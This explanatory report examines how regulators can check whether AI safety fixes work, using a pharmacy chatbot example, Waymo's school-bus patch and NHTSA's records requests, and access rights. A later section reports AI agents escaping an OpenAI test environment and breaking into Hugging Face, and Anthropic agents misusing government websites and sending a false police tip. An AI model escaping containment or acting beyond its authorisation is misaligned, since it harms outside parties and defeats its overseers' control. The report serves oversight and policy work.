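# Access to AI incident records and checking whether safety fixes work

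## What has to be known before a fix can be called effective

When an AI system in public use fails, such as a chatbot giving harmful advice or a driverless car breaking a traffic law, the company that built it usually changes the system and announces that it has fixed the problem. The records needed to check whether the failures became rarer mostly stay inside the company. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have established systems for collecting such records, but AI has little comparable. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no agreed method even for comparing AI incident data from one period to the next.

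Suppose a company builds a chatbot that a pharmacy chain uses in its app to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot occasionally recommends a painkiller dose that would damage the liver, although its instructions forbid any dose above the maximum on the label. In June the company changes the chatbot and announces a fix.

### Incidents, logs and rates

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or breaks a rule it must follow. Every chatbot reply that recommends an unsafe dose is therefore an incident, even if the customer ignores it. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when a filter blocks such a reply before the customer sees it. A *mitigation*, or fix, is a change meant to make a kind of failure rarer or less harmful.

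Other definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, use the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It requires actual harm and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "AI hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. An unsafe reply that the customer ignored is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's, so two authorities could review the same month of conversations and correctly report different totals. People applying the same rule also disagree. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies to users in distress were acceptable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's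 *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

The developer or the pharmacy chain may keep an *incident log*, a record of incidents and near misses with the time, software version and circumstances of each. A *usage log* covers all operation. An *incident report* is a notice about one incident, sent to an authority or published, and it usually contains much less than the log. The OECD format for such reports has 29 fields, of which only seven are mandatory. The date, the system's name and version, and the action taken are all optional. The format has no field for a usage figure, only a choice of deployment size, from a pilot project to widespread use. A regulator that received a thousand such reports about the pharmacy chatbot might therefore be unable to tell which incidents came before the fix and which came after.

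*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened; Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For the pharmacy chatbot, the sensible choice is the number of conversations in which a customer asks about a dose. If all conversations were counted, a surge of questions about opening hours would make the chatbot look safer. The *failure rate* is failures divided by exposure. The *detection probability* is the chance that a failure appears in the record.

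### Why a count of failures says little

A fix can lower the failure rate without lowering the number of failures if usage grows. Suppose the incident log shows ten unsafe replies in May, before the fix, and ten in July, after it. If the usage log shows 100,000 conversations about doses in May and 200,000 in July, the recorded failure rate has halved, from 1 per 10,000 conversations to 0.5.

That conclusion holds only if the log recorded the same share of failures in both months. Suppose it recorded half of them in May and a fifth in July. Then there were actually 20 failures in May and 50 in July, and the failure rate rose from 2 to 2.5 per 10,000, so the chatbot got worse.

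Such a drop in detection can easily happen by accident, because failures are rare and automatic detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the 200,000 conversations in July produce about 2,000 false alarms and at most 50 real ones. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Staff who have to read so many false alarms have good reason to make the detector flag fewer conversations. If they do this in the same update as the fix, recorded failures fall whether or not the fix works.

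Detection also depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Reporting can work very well where it is long established. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft get reported, through one main channel and at least ten others.

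Public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories, usually cannot supply the failure rate needed to judge a fix. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in one database and found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report. The months just after a fix will therefore seem to have had fewer incidents than they really had. The paper treats a lack of entries for some kind of harm as "absence of evidence", not proof of safety. A failure rate can be calculated for autonomous vehicles in California, because companies that test them there must report collisions and the state also has figures for the miles driven.

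Mengesha and colleagues applied the full correction to chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support on these subjects in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The number of bad conversations grew to about 1.7 times its 2024 level while exposure tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third. By contrast, the raw count of estimated harms in a news-based database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described large groups of users or chatbots.

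The direction of Mengesha and colleagues' result is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. The shares of bad replies come from figures that OpenAI published for "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these do not represent average traffic. The estimated improvement in use is therefore largely an improvement in a test score, multiplied by growing use. Mengesha and colleagues are also cautious. When they allowed for the uncertainty in their inputs, the reading "more exposure, less harm per use" received a weight of only 58.6%.

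### Four claims inside one announcement

"We have fixed it" can mean that the developer installed the fix, that the fixed system passes a test, that failures became less frequent in use, or that the fix caused that decrease. Developers and reporters often treat these claims as the same. But each of the first three can be true while the next is false, and checking each one requires different records.

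To show that it installed the fix, the developer needs its version history and the share of conversations that the new version handled. The share matters because installation is often partial. ChatGPT users could choose models other than the default that OpenAI had improved, and OpenAI also had to re-route sensitive conversations from those models to safer ones. In the pharmacy example, the chain's app might keep using the old version for months. Developers of physical machines also have to show first that the fix was installed, as with Waymo's software patch for robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses.

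To check a claim that a system passed a test, an evaluator needs the test questions, the scoring rule and the results for both the old and new versions. The evaluator would also want to know whether the developer had trained the system on the same questions. Some announcements report only test results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. Both figures come from internal evaluations, and the announcement gives no figure for failures in actual use.

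Checking whether failures fell in use requires both the incident log and the usage log, from before and after the fix, with the same detector and counting rule in both periods. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement claims such a fall and also reports test results, so the two can be roughly compared. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. In actual traffic, OpenAI estimated a cut of 65%. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the cut was 94% on the test and about 80% in use. For self-harm and suicide, it was 61% on the test and 65% in use, so the test does not err in a consistent direction. The test and usage figures may not compare exactly the same model versions in every case. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and outsiders can't recompute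 the falls in use because the announcement gives them only as percentages, without the numbers of failures and conversations.

The last claim, that the fix caused the fall, needs a dated record of everything else that changed. Around the time OpenAI introduced the new model, it also expanded access to crisis hotlines, re-routed conversations and added reminders to take breaks. The 65% fall for self-harm and suicide covers the improved model together with additional safeguards, and the announcement doesn't separate their effects. The best evidence would be a comparison group, such as conversations that stayed on the old version during the same weeks.

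A regulator needs to know why the failure rate fell to judge whether the improvement will last. The cause arguably doesn't matter if the regulator is concerned only with how much harm the chatbot does today. Suppose that in June a newspaper also ran a story about a poisoning, and customers with questions about large doses called a pharmacist instead of asking the chatbot. The failure rate would fall even though the fix had done nothing, and the failures would return once people forgot the story.

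### Why tests before release cannot settle what happens in use

Testing does not make these records unnecessary, because failures can be too rare for a test to catch. If the unfixed chatbot gives an unsafe dose in 2 conversations per 10,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary questions about doses will show no failures about 80% of the time, so a fix that did nothing would usually pass. Developers therefore choose hard questions. OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to produce a bad reply, which makes it easier to see a difference between two versions, but the failure rate in the test no longer reflects how often customers get a bad reply.

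Real conversations also differ from test questions in ways that nobody has fully listed. They can be very long, and OpenAI treats long conversations as a particularly challenging setting that needs its own tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the link between test results and real-world behaviour as an unsolved problem. It adds that the evidence that safety measures for the most advanced AI systems work is "severely limited", partly because some of these measures have no sustained record of use.

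A test result can also become outdated when the system or its users change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such changes to systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. In May 2025, somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer supplies with every conversation, so changing it can make an earlier test result invalid overnight. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. The new users may well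 ask different questions from the people whose conversations inspired the test.

Tests are still useful, because a fix that fails its test is very unlikely to work in use, and testing takes far less time and effort than months of observation. But passing a test doesn't establish whether the fix reduces failures in use.

### Who sees what

The *developer*, here the chatbot company, builds the system, and the *deployer*, here the pharmacy chain, puts it to use. One company can be both. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI develops, hosts and offers ChatGPT itself, whereas the language-learning company Duolingo built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. A *regulator* is a public authority with power over the product. An *independent evaluator* is a person or body outside both the developer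 and the regulator that tests or audits the system. The *affected people* are the customers and anyone else a failure harms.

| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Version history, its own tests, and the conversations if it runs the system on its own servers | What customers did after the conversation; conversations on a deployer's servers |
| Deployer | Conversations in its own app, complaints, number of users | How the developer changed and tested the system; failures at other deployers |
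| Regulator | Incident reports that the law requires, complaints, press stories | Most near misses, and the incident and usage logs unless it can demand them |
| Independent evaluator | The system's answers to the evaluator's own questions, public databases, whatever the developer agrees to share | Real conversations, and how many there were |
| Affected people | Their own conversation and what came of it | Whether it happened to others, and under which software version |

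The table describes the usual case, but where a model runs can change it. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, deployers can run it on their own machines, and no single party has a log of all its use. Privacy also limits what can be known, since users and deployers often expect the company that hosts a model not to look at their conversations.

Public databases do not give outsiders all the records they need. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions are voluntary, so these databases usually lack sensitive material, such as the reasoning a system wrote before it acted, which investigators often need to find a cause. The people affected may hold the only evidence that a failure did harm. For example, the developer's log may show the unsafe dose, but only the customer or the family knows whether anybody took it.

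### The order of the work

1. Write down what counts as a failure and what counts as exposure.
2. Establish when the developer installed the fix, and for what share of use.
3. Obtain the incident and usage logs, or find out which parts are missing.
4. Check that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them.
5. Compare failure rates before and after the fix, allowing for changes in detection.
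6. Look for other causes of any change.
7. Test the system independently, above all where the records are thin.
8. Close the case, keep watching, or reopen it if the failures return.

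## One fix followed from patch to federal query: Waymo and stopped school buses

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, installed a software patch to keep its cars from passing school buses while children were getting on or off. A year later the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the patch had worked. The public record of the case is unusually large, because many of the buses carry cameras and the regulator publishes much of its correspondence. However, it doesn't include how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus.

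Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In this section, an incident is a Waymo car passing such a bus, and exposure is the number of such buses that Waymo cars encountered.

### From Atlanta to the patch

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no human driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the far side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from the press and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, but NHTSA thought others likely because Waymo's cars were covering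 about two million miles a week.

Waymo first said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a December 2025 news report. That month, Waymo gave NHTSA a different explanation for the wider problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the agency of a recall. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

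The release went out broadly in mid-September, and the first event Waymo traced to it happened on 22 September. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA described one that stopped, so these may be two events. Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of the six happened before the release, the release cannot explain it.

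In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing extended stop arms at a higher rate. On 5 November Waymo began installing the fix and assured the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which had been recording violations, that software updates were in place. Installation finished on 17 November.

Three days later the district's lawyers replied with a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school bus hours. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*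 (2025).

The five violations after the assurance did not necessarily involve cars with the fix, because some cars still ran the old software until 17 November and the district could not tell which. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* nevertheless placed all five after 17 November. To tell which violations happened after the fix, an evaluator needs to know which software version each car was running when it passed the bus.

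### A recall without new software

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused operations, whether it had developed a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the update that Waymo had finished installing in November, so the recall brought no new software. The safety engineer Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts the recall as another failed attempt at a fix. But by Waymo's account there had been only one patch, so the violations in December and January are evidence against that patch.

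Koopman's objection to Waymo's explanation is stronger. The recall covers cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon, but Koopman writes that many of the videos show cars that neither stopped nor visibly slowed. Waymo also attributed 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations there need another explanation, unless Waymo had not yet received citations for them.

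In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the district's total to 24. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but gave no figures (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026).

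### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo's explanation for its recall does not cover the cause of the 12 January violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

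The November patch changed how the car weighs the risk of blocking a bus against the need to stay where it is. That makes little difference when the car moves because a remote assistant has told it there is nothing to wait for. Waymo might reduce these errors by training the assistants better, showing them clearer video, or keeping the car still whenever its own sensors detect the flashing lights. The remote assistance records would show how often this kind of error happened and whether the cars asked for help more often after the update, in which case the patch may have replaced some software errors with human ones.

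This violation probably doesn't count against the patch under the recall's definition of failure, because the car did not move off to avoid blocking the bus. It does count if failure means passing a stopped school bus. The broader definition is better for deciding whether the problem is over, since the danger to a child is the same either way. The narrower one helps show which part of the problem the patch addressed.

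NHTSA closed its evaluation and on 6 November 2026 opened recall query RQ26006. It uses recall queries to check whether a recall's remedy worked, as it did for Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA wrote in the opening text that "a majority" of the reported incidents it identified during the evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

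### What NHTSA asked Waymo for

The best model in this case for other regulators is a letter that NHTSA sent on 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It contains 12 numbered requests. These are the ones that bear most on whether the fix worked:

| Request | Records | Use in checking the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2(f) | How many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus | Exposure |
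| 4 | Totals of complaints, field reports, lawsuits and citations | Shows through which channels failures come to light |
| 5 | For each incident: software version, date, time, GPS position, and when the car asked for remote help | Sorts incidents into before and after, car by car |
| 6(b) | How Waymo first learned of each incident | Shows what Waymo's own monitoring misses |
| 8 | Video from at least 30 seconds before a violation to 30 seconds after it, video of any remote assistance, and an explanation of the car's decisions | Lets NHTSA check the cause itself |
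| 9 | All related tests and analyses, including drafts | Allows a comparison of test results with results in use |
| 10 | Every related design change since March 2020, and any that might follow within 120 days | Reveals other reasons for a rise or fall |
| 11 | Policies on remote assistance, on detecting stopped buses and on monitoring | Covers causes outside the driving software |

NHTSA also wrote a usable counting rule. Under it, a car commits the "subject behavior" if it passes a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or just finishing, or if it passes at any time while the stop arm is out. The rule is broader than the defect Waymo described a week later, so it would count cars that never slowed.

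Request 2(f) of the letter produces one lifetime total of encounters with stopped school buses per vehicle. A car that met 400 stopped buses might have met 300 of them before the patch or only 50, so the total cannot be used to calculate failure rates before and after the patch. A regulator that copies the letter should ask for encounters by week, city and software version, with separate counts for buses with active signals and buses that were parked.

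The definition of an incident is also too narrow, because it covers cases in which Waymo knows of an "allegation" and so might leave out violations that only Waymo noticed. Request 6 mentions incidents that Waymo identified internally, so NHTSA evidently wanted these too, but the definition should include them explicitly. The totals under request 4 are not a count of incidents, because NHTSA told Waymo to count a complaint and a citation about the same event separately.

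The incident requests also stop at 3 December 2025, only 16 days after Waymo finished installing the patch. Checking whether a fix works requires collecting the same kinds of records at regular intervals. NHTSA must have obtained some later information, since it knew of the January violations.

NHTSA could require Waymo to answer the letter, which it sent under 49 U.S.C. § 30166, a section of federal vehicle safety law that lets it investigate and demand reports. A company that doesn't respond fully and on time can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to respond and would have to list any document it withheld as legally privileged, with the reason.

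However, Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and submit a redacted copy for the public. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and sent Waymo a nearly identical list of questions. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the questions are legible but the answers are blank.

### What the cameras, Waymo and NHTSA could each see

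School Transportation News reports that all 519 of Austin's general and special education buses carry cameras. Software picks out likely violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter the clips, and the school district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. The cameras were installed before the patch, so Austin's count is the best public series of violations from before and after it. But the count includes only vehicles that passed stopped buses, not the Waymo cars that stopped correctly, and the clips don't show which software version a car was running or whether a remote assistant was involved. Koopman points out that similar violations probably go unrecorded in districts without cameras.

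Waymo can see the car's side of each encounter, including the software version and any exchange with a remote assistant. It probably has something close to the exposure figures, because it owns all the affected vehicles and had noticed in October that the rate of violations was rising. Its records can still miss the worst failures, because a car that never recognises a bus may log neither a violation nor an encounter. Waymo's first explanation of the Atlanta incident, that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, describes roughly this kind of failure. Waymo might learn of such a case only from a citation or a bystander's video.

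NHTSA can compare the two sets of records, which neither the district nor Waymo can do alone. By matching each camera clip to Waymo's log, it can count the violations on camera that Waymo had missed.

The closest thing to a public exposure figure is a remark Waymo's safety chief made in January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes him as saying that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and he did not say how many of the encounters were in Austin or how many of the buses had their signals on.

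Without that figure, it is also hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Koopman estimates that Austin had about 200 Waymo cars, so 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for cars with human drivers. But robotaxis drive perhaps four times as far as private cars, since NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles come to 1,000 miles per car per week. Per mile, Waymo's violation rate looks about three times the human rate. This is still unfavourable to Waymo, but the comparison is shaky because miles are a poor substitute for encounters with buses.

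### Why neither side's summary settles the question

Austin's own counts don't show a large improvement in the first two months after the update. The district recorded 19 violations in about the first 13 weeks of the school year. By mid-January it had recorded at least five more, and the NTSB mentions a sixth on 14 January. Those six fell within about five and a half school weeks, so the rate went from about 1.5 violations per week to 1.1. However, the district learned of three of the original 19 only after 18 November, and if all three happened after the update, the rate rose from 1.2 to 1.6 per week. Such small numbers are compatible with no change. They are also compatible with a real improvement per encounter with a stopped bus if Waymo was driving more in Austin, and Koopman notes that it had just expanded its service area there.

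NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix could mean that they became more or less frequent, depending on the size of the majority and how long NHTSA kept counting. If the count runs until November 2026, the period after the fix contains about 35 school weeks, against 13 before it. About 73% of incidents would then have come after the fix if the weekly number had stayed the same. If the true share was 55%, the weekly number fell by more than half. If it was 90%, the weekly number more than tripled. But if NHTSA stopped counting in mid-January, the later period was only about six school weeks long, and even a 55% share would mean that the weekly number more than doubled.

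School weeks are only a rough substitute for exposure, because the fleet changed too. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the query covers a similar number, 2,895, but the query includes only about three quarters of Waymo's cars, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), so the whole fleet has nearly 3,900. The failure rate per bus encounter fell more than the weekly numbers suggest if the cars in the query met more buses than before, and less if the other quarter of the fleet took over some of their trips.

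The published counts are not enough to confirm that most incidents came after the fix. Austin knew of 16 violations on 18 November, and Atlanta's six known cases at that point dated from 11 November or earlier, so at least 22 incidents came before the remedy was complete or within a day of it. For a majority to have come later, NHTSA must know of at least 23 more, provided that its total includes the first 22. Reports up to the end of January account for at most 12 of these, nine in Austin and three in Atlanta, which leaves at least 11 others. Those may have happened after January or come from Waymo's own records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news site's reading of the full filing, reports that NHTSA listed eight Austin citations and kept both the manufacturer's count and the total confidential. News stories in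 November 2026 added to the confusion by repeating the old totals of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta next to the statement that most incidents came after the fix.

Waymo claims to have received no citations since March. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at 1.5 violations a week, the cameras should have caught about 30. Catching none by luck would be almost impossible. If the cameras and the police worked as before and Waymo still drove during school hours, something improved.

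But the claim is weak evidence that the November patch worked. It implies that Waymo was still receiving citations as late as March, four months after the patch was complete, so any improvement more likely came from a later change. Waymo may have updated the software again, retrained its remote assistants or routed its cars away from school buses. Avoiding buses would protect children by reducing encounters, but it might leave the failure rate per encounter unchanged.

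A citation also requires a bus camera to record the car and the police to decide to act. Waymo also drives in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where a lack of citations means little unless the buses carry cameras. The period since March includes more than two months of summer, when Waymo's cars encounter almost no school buses.

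## Does checking a fix require guaranteed access?

NHTSA could order Waymo to hand over records of its cars' encounters with school buses. Many authorities that deal with AI developers have no such power and rely on what the developers choose to share. Whether they need *guaranteed access*, a legal right to see records without the developer's consent, depends largely on whether anyone outside the company can count the failures. Austin's school buses carry cameras, so the school district could count Waymo's violations itself. Outsiders can't count failures in a chatbot's private conversations, or in a system that a developer runs only in its own laboratory.

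### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test of voluntary disclosure because OpenAI disclosed a lot, publishing a 37-page report and letting outside researchers read internal records.

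Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the core of the attack to 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. A duty to report known incidents would not have led OpenAI to report this one before 20 July, because it didn't know its agents were responsible.

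The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their own 91-page analysis. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment from OpenAI. The nonprofits found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

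The researchers did not examine the fix. Their scope statement, reposted by the blog beSpacific (2026), excludes OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remediation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed to such limits at OpenAI's request. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, objected that the researchers could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity.

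OpenAI says it has tightened network restrictions, isolated its test environments better and improved its monitoring. To check whether agents now escape less often, an outsider would need to know how many test runs there were before and after these changes, and in how many of them agents escaped or tried to. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI ruled out that kind of check.

On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had also disclosed security lapses, and asked for the logs. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says both companies replied without releasing them, but Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI provided some logs on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said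 how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the software enclosure meant to confine it. A failure rate can't be calculated without that number. The members had asked by letter, without a subpoena, so the companies could leave the question unanswered.

### The case for a guaranteed right

Without such a right, usually only the developer judges whether its fix works. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had misused government websites during evaluations, and that one had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic stopped running some evaluations, moved others offline, restricted some of the tools its models use to reach the internet, and built software to detect and block such behaviour. The Super Intelligence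 Force, a new US office for AI oversight, then publicly repeated what Anthropic had told it, that the activity was over, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

Taking the evaluations offline probably protects outside websites. But like keeping robotaxis away from school buses, it reduces exposure without necessarily lowering the failure rate.

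Voluntary disclosure also misses whatever the developer has not looked for. Anthropic found the incidents only after it began searching its old transcripts in July, following OpenAI's admission. Other cases come out by accident or not at all. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, points out that nobody in government can say how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

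Openness also puts companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. If a developer publishes its failure rates from before and after a fix, everyone sees the earlier rate, and a competitor that publishes nothing looks safer.

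GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the Hugging Face breach to show where existing rules fall short. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting in their state. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The brief makes seven recommendations, which would help a regulator check a fix in different ways:

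| GovAI's recommendation | How it would help to check a fix |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Gives more events to count, so a change shows sooner |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Covers cases like the Hugging Face breach |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Lets an outsider find the cause that the fix has to remove |
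| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Shows whose system failed, which took OpenAI a week to learn |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Keeps the records from before the fix |
| Pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly | May stop developers from recording less |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow up on them, and spread the lessons across the industry | Shows whether the developer made the promised changes |

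The brief is mainly about discovering incidents and learning from them. A regulator that followed all seven of its recommendations might still not know whether a fix worked. The last recommendation includes follow-up to make sure that developers implement their changes, which would show whether a fix is installed but not whether failures became rarer. None of the seven mentions exposure. An eighth recommendation should require reports of both failures and exposure at regular intervals after a fix.

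The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, which risks producing mechanisms poorly suited to their purpose. This applies here because a system designed to raise the alarm quickly will not collect the figures needed months later to check whether a fix worked.

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that can compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body would open investigations only on clear triggers and limit each one to a single incident. These limits make the proposal easier for companies to accept, but an investigation may well end before the fix has been in place long enough to judge, so some other authority would have to keep monitoring it.

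OpenAI has asked Congress for national requirements that include independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how much developers would have to show, and to whom.

### Three strengths of access

The weakest form of guaranteed access is *triggered reporting*, in which the developer must notify an authority when a defined event happens. With *records on demand*, the authority can order the developer to produce particular documents, as NHTSA did with Waymo. *Standing access* gives the authority a continuing view of incidents and exposure, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The table shows how far each form lets an authority check the four claims that "we have fixed it" may contain.

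| Claim | Triggered reporting | Records on demand | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer installed the fix | Only if reports give software versions and dates | Yes, from the version history | Yes, while installation is under way |
| The fixed system passes a test | No, unless the report includes results | Yes, if the developer kept the questions and results | Yes, and the authority can ask for new tests |
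| Failures became rarer in use | No, though a repeat can show that they continue | Yes, if the order covers failures and exposure before and after | Yes, and it shows if failures return |
| The fix caused the fall | No | Sometimes, from a dated list of other changes | Most likely, if some users stay on the old version for comparison |

Triggered reporting is a poor way to check a fix because the events that trigger a report are usually rare. The pharmacy chatbot gives 2 unsafe replies per 10,000 conversations about doses and has 100,000 such conversations a month, so it gives 60 unsafe replies in three months. If the law requires a report only when a customer is injured, and one unsafe reply in 100 leads to an injury, those 60 replies produce 0.6 reports on average. Even if the developer's fix does nothing, there is a 55% chance that the regulator will receive no reports in the three months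 after it.

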